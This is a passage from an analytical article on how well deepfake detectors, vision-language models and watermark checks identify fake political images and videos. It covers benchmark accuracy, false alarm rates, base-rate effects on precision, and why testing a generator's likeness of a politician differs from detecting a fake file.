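| KitwareDetector | DARPA programme | 0.57 | 99.4% | 0.54 | 100% |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 0.96 | 5.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hive Moderation | Commercial | 0.94 | 18.5% | 0.78 | 66.0% |
| Incode | Commercial | 0.53 | 2.6% | 0.45 | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | Vision-language model | 0.97 | 18.0% | 0.85 | 36.9% |

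Of the academic classifiers, SRM had the highest AUC for images and PG-FDD had the highest for videos. The DARPA detectors did worst, probably because their developers had trained them on an older type of generator and the programme had ended. Several companies advertised an accuracy of more than 98%, but four of the nine commercial tools classified fewer than 65% of the images correctly.

Accuracy is a poor measure of these detectors because most of the items were fake. The paper gives 214 fake images and 18 real ones, but its results fit 200 and 32. One model, LLaVA-v1.5-13B, called every image fake and was right 86.2% of the time, which is 200 out of 232. Only four commercial tools beat that score on images, and none of the three that accepted videos beat the 81.5% they would have scored by calling every video fake. Incode was 91% accurate on the images it accepted, but its AUC was so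 low that it ranked fakes above real images barely more often than chance.

The false alarm rates are very uncertain because the tests included so few real images. Reality Defender's published figures imply that it flagged 4 of 32 real images, or 12.5%, but the true rate could be from about 4% to 29%. The academic classifiers were tested on even fewer real images, apparently 15, because the researchers left out pictures without a detectable face. SRM's AUC of 0.75 therefore has a margin of error of about 0.11.

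GPT-5 and Hive had high AUCs for images, meaning that their scores usually ranked fakes above real images. They still missed nearly a fifth of the fakes because the usual threshold of 50% was too high. A lower threshold would catch more, but finding a good one requires a set of files already known to be real or fake, which an ordinary user rarely has.

The definition of a fake also affects the results. The annotators counted memes, cartoons and photographs altered by hand as fake, but the researchers asked the vision-language models how likely each item was to be AI-generated. A model that correctly gave a hand-edited photograph a low probability would therefore have missed an item the annotators counted as fake.

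Simple manipulations mostly had little effect on the detectors, although the abstract describes the detectors as vulnerable to them. Lin and colleagues compressed, blurred and rotated the files and changed their colours and brightness. The AUC changed by no more than about 10% for most of the academic and DARPA detectors, and by no more than about 5% for most vision-language models. The files had already been through social media, so a little more compression made little difference. A few detectors were strongly affected, including Qwen-VL-Max by changes in colour. The paper reports no such test for the commercial tools, which were expensive to use.

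### Videos of politicians who do not exist

Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *CivicBench*, avoided the shortage of real material by generating a much larger test set. They wrote 1,350 prompts for scenes such as speeches, debates and protests, and ran each through eight open-weight video generators, producing 10,800 clips. All the politicians in these clips are invented, including Naomi Solberg, an opposition leader who addresses the parliament of Norvenia. For comparison, they collected 2,632 real clips, mainly from official sources such as the White House, the US Senate and the Kremlin.

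Six published detectors had AUCs between 0.45 and 0.78 on these clips. The best, a classifier that examines individual frames, had reached 0.96 on a general set of AI-generated videos. Another, STREAM, fell from 0.99 to 0.71. Two detectors scored real clips as more likely to be synthetic than the generated ones, partly because they responded to frame rate.

False alarms also increased. The researchers had set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of real videos in the general set. At the same thresholds, the published detectors flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of the real political clips and 15.9% to 25.9% of clips from the US State Department. Tiny deliberate changes to the pixels reduced the published detectors' reliability much further, on both fake and real footage.

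The researchers' own detector, Tau-Anchor, did much better, with an AUC of 0.94. With thresholds set to allow 5% false alarms on the political clips, it found 78% of the generated ones, while no earlier detector found more than 39%. But on a separate set of 71 real official statements and 213 fakes, its AUC was only 0.72, though no published detector exceeded 0.46.

Naomi Solberg is not a real person, so no generator could have learned her face. A likeness test would have nothing to measure in these clips, yet Tau-Anchor could identify most of them as synthetic. A file can contain traces of a generator whether or not it shows a particular person.

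### Unfamiliar generators and doubtful answers

A detector would be safer to use if it could indicate when its answer is likely to be wrong. Gardoș (2026), in *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this on 2,000 real and 2,000 synthetic images. The images came from a large public collection, and each had a caption, prompt or other description containing a political word or name, such as "election" or "macron".

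Gardoș trained two standard networks on 2,800 of the images and tested them on 600 others. He then repeated the test with fakes from generators whose images were not in the training set.

| Network | Accuracy, familiar generators | Accuracy, new generators | AUC, familiar generators | AUC, new generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 97% | 90% | 0.999 | 0.942 |
| ResNet-18 | 93% | 86% | 0.994 | 0.905 |

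The error rate roughly tripled for the first network and doubled for the second. Results on new generators are more relevant to a newsroom, because forgers can switch to a new model as soon as it appears. Even these results may understate the error rate, since the same politicians could appear in both the training and test images.

Gardoș also checked whether the networks' stated confidence was justified. If a network is 80% confident about a group of images, it should be right about 80% of them. A common measure of the mismatch sorts the answers into bins by confidence and calculates

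ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) |acc_b − conf_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total, acc_b is the share of correct answers in the bin and conf_b is their average confidence. A value of 0 is ideal. For EfficientNet-B4 it was 0.067 with familiar generators and 0.108 with new ones.

Dividing the network's raw score by a constant reduced the mismatch to 0.055 for new generators but increased it to 0.148 for familiar ones. The increase is odd, because Gardoș had chosen the constant using familiar generators. An editor usually doesn't know whether the generator behind a file is familiar to her detector, so she wouldn't know whether to apply this correction.

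Another technique runs the network 20 times on the same image, each time with random parts switched off, and measures how much the answers vary. The variation was almost always greater for wrong answers than for right ones. But most of those wrong answers also had low confidence, which the editor could have seen without the extra runs. Among answers with similar confidence, greater variation clearly went with more errors only at around 90% confidence, where the error rate was just 2.5 to 4 percentage points higher. The technique could help a newsroom decide which confident answers a person should check again, but it would not find most of the mistakes.

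### Asking a chatbot

Many people ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. Researchers at the Brennan Center generated fake election material, then asked chatbots whether it was authentic. Ahmed reports that most chatbots got it wrong, even with images they had generated themselves.

This has also happened outside a test. RNZ (2025) carried a report about a fabricated photograph of Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker at the centre of a corruption scandal. When people asked a chatbot to verify the picture, it failed to identify the fake, even though it had generated the picture itself.

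These failures seem hard to reconcile with GPT-5's AUC of 0.97 for images in the test by Lin and colleagues. The age of the fakes may explain much of the difference. Lin and colleagues used fakes that had circulated for months or years, and they suggest that the paid chatbots could look up information about them online. The Brennan Center's fakes were new, so there was no such information to find. A trial by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact fits this explanation. It recorded 39 major chatbot errors in five months, including one in which most models identified an AI-generated picture of an aeroplane window as real. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. Chatbots may therefore be most useful after a human fact-checker has already investigated an image.

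Chatbots could detect new fakes better by checking for the marks that California's AI Transparency Act has required large generators to include in their images since August 2026. Most chatbots don't check for them, according to *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026).

### The golf-course pictures

Around the start of December 2026, pictures that appeared to show Donald Trump kissing his assistant Natalie Harp on a golf course spread on Threads, X and Instagram. Novak (2026), in *That’s Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, ran them through several detectors. ZeroGPT, which appears near the top of Google's results for people checking an image, rated the picture "93% real", and imagedetector.com also classified it as real with high confidence.

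Novak then checked the pictures for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google developed and OpenAI also uses. Novak found the watermark and traced the pictures to OpenAI's tools. There were at least two versions, one pixelated and one sharper, and both contained the watermark, which also survived editing in Photoshop.

The face was a poor likeness of Harp. Novak suggests that generators had too little data about her, since she had attracted little attention until a few months earlier. Anyone who compared the picture with a real photograph of her could see that it showed a different woman. But it could still have been a real photograph of Trump with someone else, so the editor also needed to check for a watermark to find out whether it was fake.

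A likeness test before the pictures appeared would probably have given Harp a low score. An assessor who treated that as a sign of low risk would have been wrong, since people shared the pictures anyway. Nover and Waldvogel (2026) reported in *REVEALED* that earlier fakes of the same supposed scene had attracted millions of views in September. One of those showed little of the woman's face, according to Novak, so likeness hardly mattered.

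The watermark wasn't conclusive either. Over the Thanksgiving weekend, Congressman Ro Khanna posted a photograph with the same kind of watermark, and many people called it fake. Khanna said the photograph was real and that he had used AI only to hide some family pictures in the background. If so, the watermark correctly showed that an AI tool had processed the file, and people drew the wrong conclusion from it. Novak was confident that the golf-course pictures were fake partly because no reliable source had other evidence of the scene.

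The check also worked because OpenAI had marked the pictures and a tool for finding the mark was available. Such tools are still far from universal. *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, a study by Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS, examined thirteen large companies after new Californian and European rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six companies' tools, only one recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

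According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, the state hopes to label all generated content as fake and, eventually, a significant share of real content as real. Checking a press photograph with a valid record from the camera would then not require a classifier. But most existing photographs have no such record, so a missing record would not make a picture suspicious.

### Why most flagged files can be real

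Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the files it flags if fakes are rare. The share of flagged files that are really fake, the detector's precision, is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)(1 − s))

where π is the share of fakes among all the files, r is the detector's recall and s is its specificity.

Suppose a platform checks 10,000 political pictures, of which 1% are fake, using a detector with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The detector flags 90 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real pictures. If the platform removed all 585 flagged pictures, about 85% of those removed would be real.

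The same detector is much more useful to an editor who checks only pictures that already look suspicious. If half of those pictures are fake, about 95% of the ones it flags will be fake. Precision measured in one setting therefore can't be assumed in another. We can learn little about precision on an ordinary feed from Lin and colleagues' results, because 86% of their images were fake.

The assumed recall of 90% is high for political videos. In the CivicBench study, the best earlier detector found 39% of the generated clips at the same 95% specificity. If 1% of the clips on a platform were fake, only about 7% of the clips it flagged would be fake. With Tau-Anchor, the figure would be about 14%.

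False alarms also do political damage, because they help people dismiss genuine evidence. Cakiroglu and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Trump dismissed a White House video as AI-generated after his own team had described it as genuine. A detector that wrongly flagged the video would have seemed to give his claim technical support. Platforms can limit the damage by having a person review flagged files and seeking other evidence before removing or labelling them.

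### Why a likeness test is not deepfake detection

The table compares a likeness test with the three kinds of detection.

| | Likeness test | Trained classifier | Detector for one person | Watermark or provenance check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the test | A generator's pictures of a named person | One file | One file, usually a video | One file |
| Timing | Before or after the generator's release | Once the file exists | Once the file exists | Once the file exists, if the tool marked it |
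| Requirements | Access to the generator, and a judge who can recognise the person | The file, and training data with similar fakes | The file, and plenty of authentic footage | The file with its mark intact, and a tool that can read it |
| Production routes covered | Prompting by name | Any route that leaves familiar traces | Routes that change how the person looks or moves | Any route through a tool that adds marks |
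| Cost of a false alarm | Needless restrictions on a generator | People dismiss real material | People dismiss a real speech | People dismiss a real photograph that someone retouched with AI |
| Cost of a miss | Too little scrutiny of a capable generator | A fake passes as real | A fake of the person passes as real | An unmarked fake appears to be clean |

A likeness score depends on a generator and a person, while a detector's score depends on a file:

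likeness score = f(generator, person)

detector score = g(file)

Suppose an editor has two pictures of Emmanuel Macron, a press photograph and a fake made with SDXL. The likeness score for SDXL and Macron is the same whichever picture she looks at, so it can't help her tell them apart. It shows at most that SDXL could have produced such a picture.

A detector has the opposite limitation. Before a company releases a generator, no files from it are in circulation to check. The company could run a detector on sample pictures, but the result would show how easily that detector recognises the generator's traces. The detector could still miss pictures from a generator that can't produce a recognisable likeness of any politician. If it missed most of them, it might simply be out of date, as the drop in accuracy on new generators in Gardoș's study suggests.

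The researchers presented the G7 experiment as "deepfake detection", but the judge accepted or rejected each picture according to whom it seemed to show. Every picture they scored for likeness came from a generator, so a perfect detector would have flagged them all, including those that looked nothing like the leader. The differences between the four generators' scores therefore reflect apparent likeness and do not show whether anyone could detect the pictures as fakes.

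Confusing the two kinds of test has practical consequences. A platform that bought a likeness test to moderate uploads could not use it for that purpose, because the test evaluates generators rather than individual images. A regulator that accepted a good detector as proof of a generator's safety would be assuming that every platform uses the detector and that every forger leaves traces it can detect.

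### Whether likeness scores could improve a detector

Likeness scores could still help developers choose training data, for example by checking whom the synthetic pictures actually show. Gardoș selected pictures by their descriptions, so a synthetic picture could count as political because its prompt named Macron, even if it didn't look like him.

If a generator often fails to depict a person, a classifier trained on its pictures could learn to associate that person's face with real photographs. In a hypothetical case, a developer collects 1,000 real photographs of Giorgia Meloni and generates 1,000 pictures by prompting with her name, but only 200 look like her. Of the 1,200 training pictures that show her face, 83% are real. The classifier can reduce its errors by treating her face as a sign that a picture is real, and it will then be more likely to accept a convincing fake of her made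 from a photograph.

A likeness test would reveal the problem before training. The developer could then add fakes made from reference images until Meloni's face was equally common among the real and fake images. Conversely, if the training data contained many good fakes of Trump and few real photographs of him, the classifier might learn to treat his face as a sign that an image is fake.

Researchers could test whether this matters fairly easily. They could train one classifier on pictures selected by name and another on the same number of pictures with the faces balanced, then compare the two on real and fake pictures of politicians who appear in neither training set. They would also need fakes of politicians who do appear in training, because a learned link between a face and authenticity should cause the most errors there.

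Likeness scores are less useful for deciding which generators to include. Gardoș's results show that including the right ones matters, and a generator that can depict many politicians from their names is a reasonable candidate. But forgers also use photographs, and open-weight video generators can produce convincing footage of a politician who doesn't exist. Records of which tools people have used for fakes, and each generator's popularity and accessibility, would be better guides. A likeness score might help with a new generator that has no such record.

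Developers of detectors built for a single person have even less reason to rely on likeness scores. They need to know who is likely to become a target and whether enough authentic footage of that person exists. Politicians with high scores tend to be famous and have plenty of footage, so developers could choose them without a likeness test.

A likeness score could also affect how suspicious an editor should be before she runs a detector. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule gives

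odds after the result = odds before the result × (r / (1 − s))

for a picture that the detector flags. With a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%, a flag multiplies the odds by 18. If politicians with high likeness scores really did appear in more fakes, the editor could start with higher odds for them. Until someone shows that they do, after accounting for fame, she has better grounds for suspicion in where the picture came from and whether anyone else photographed the event.
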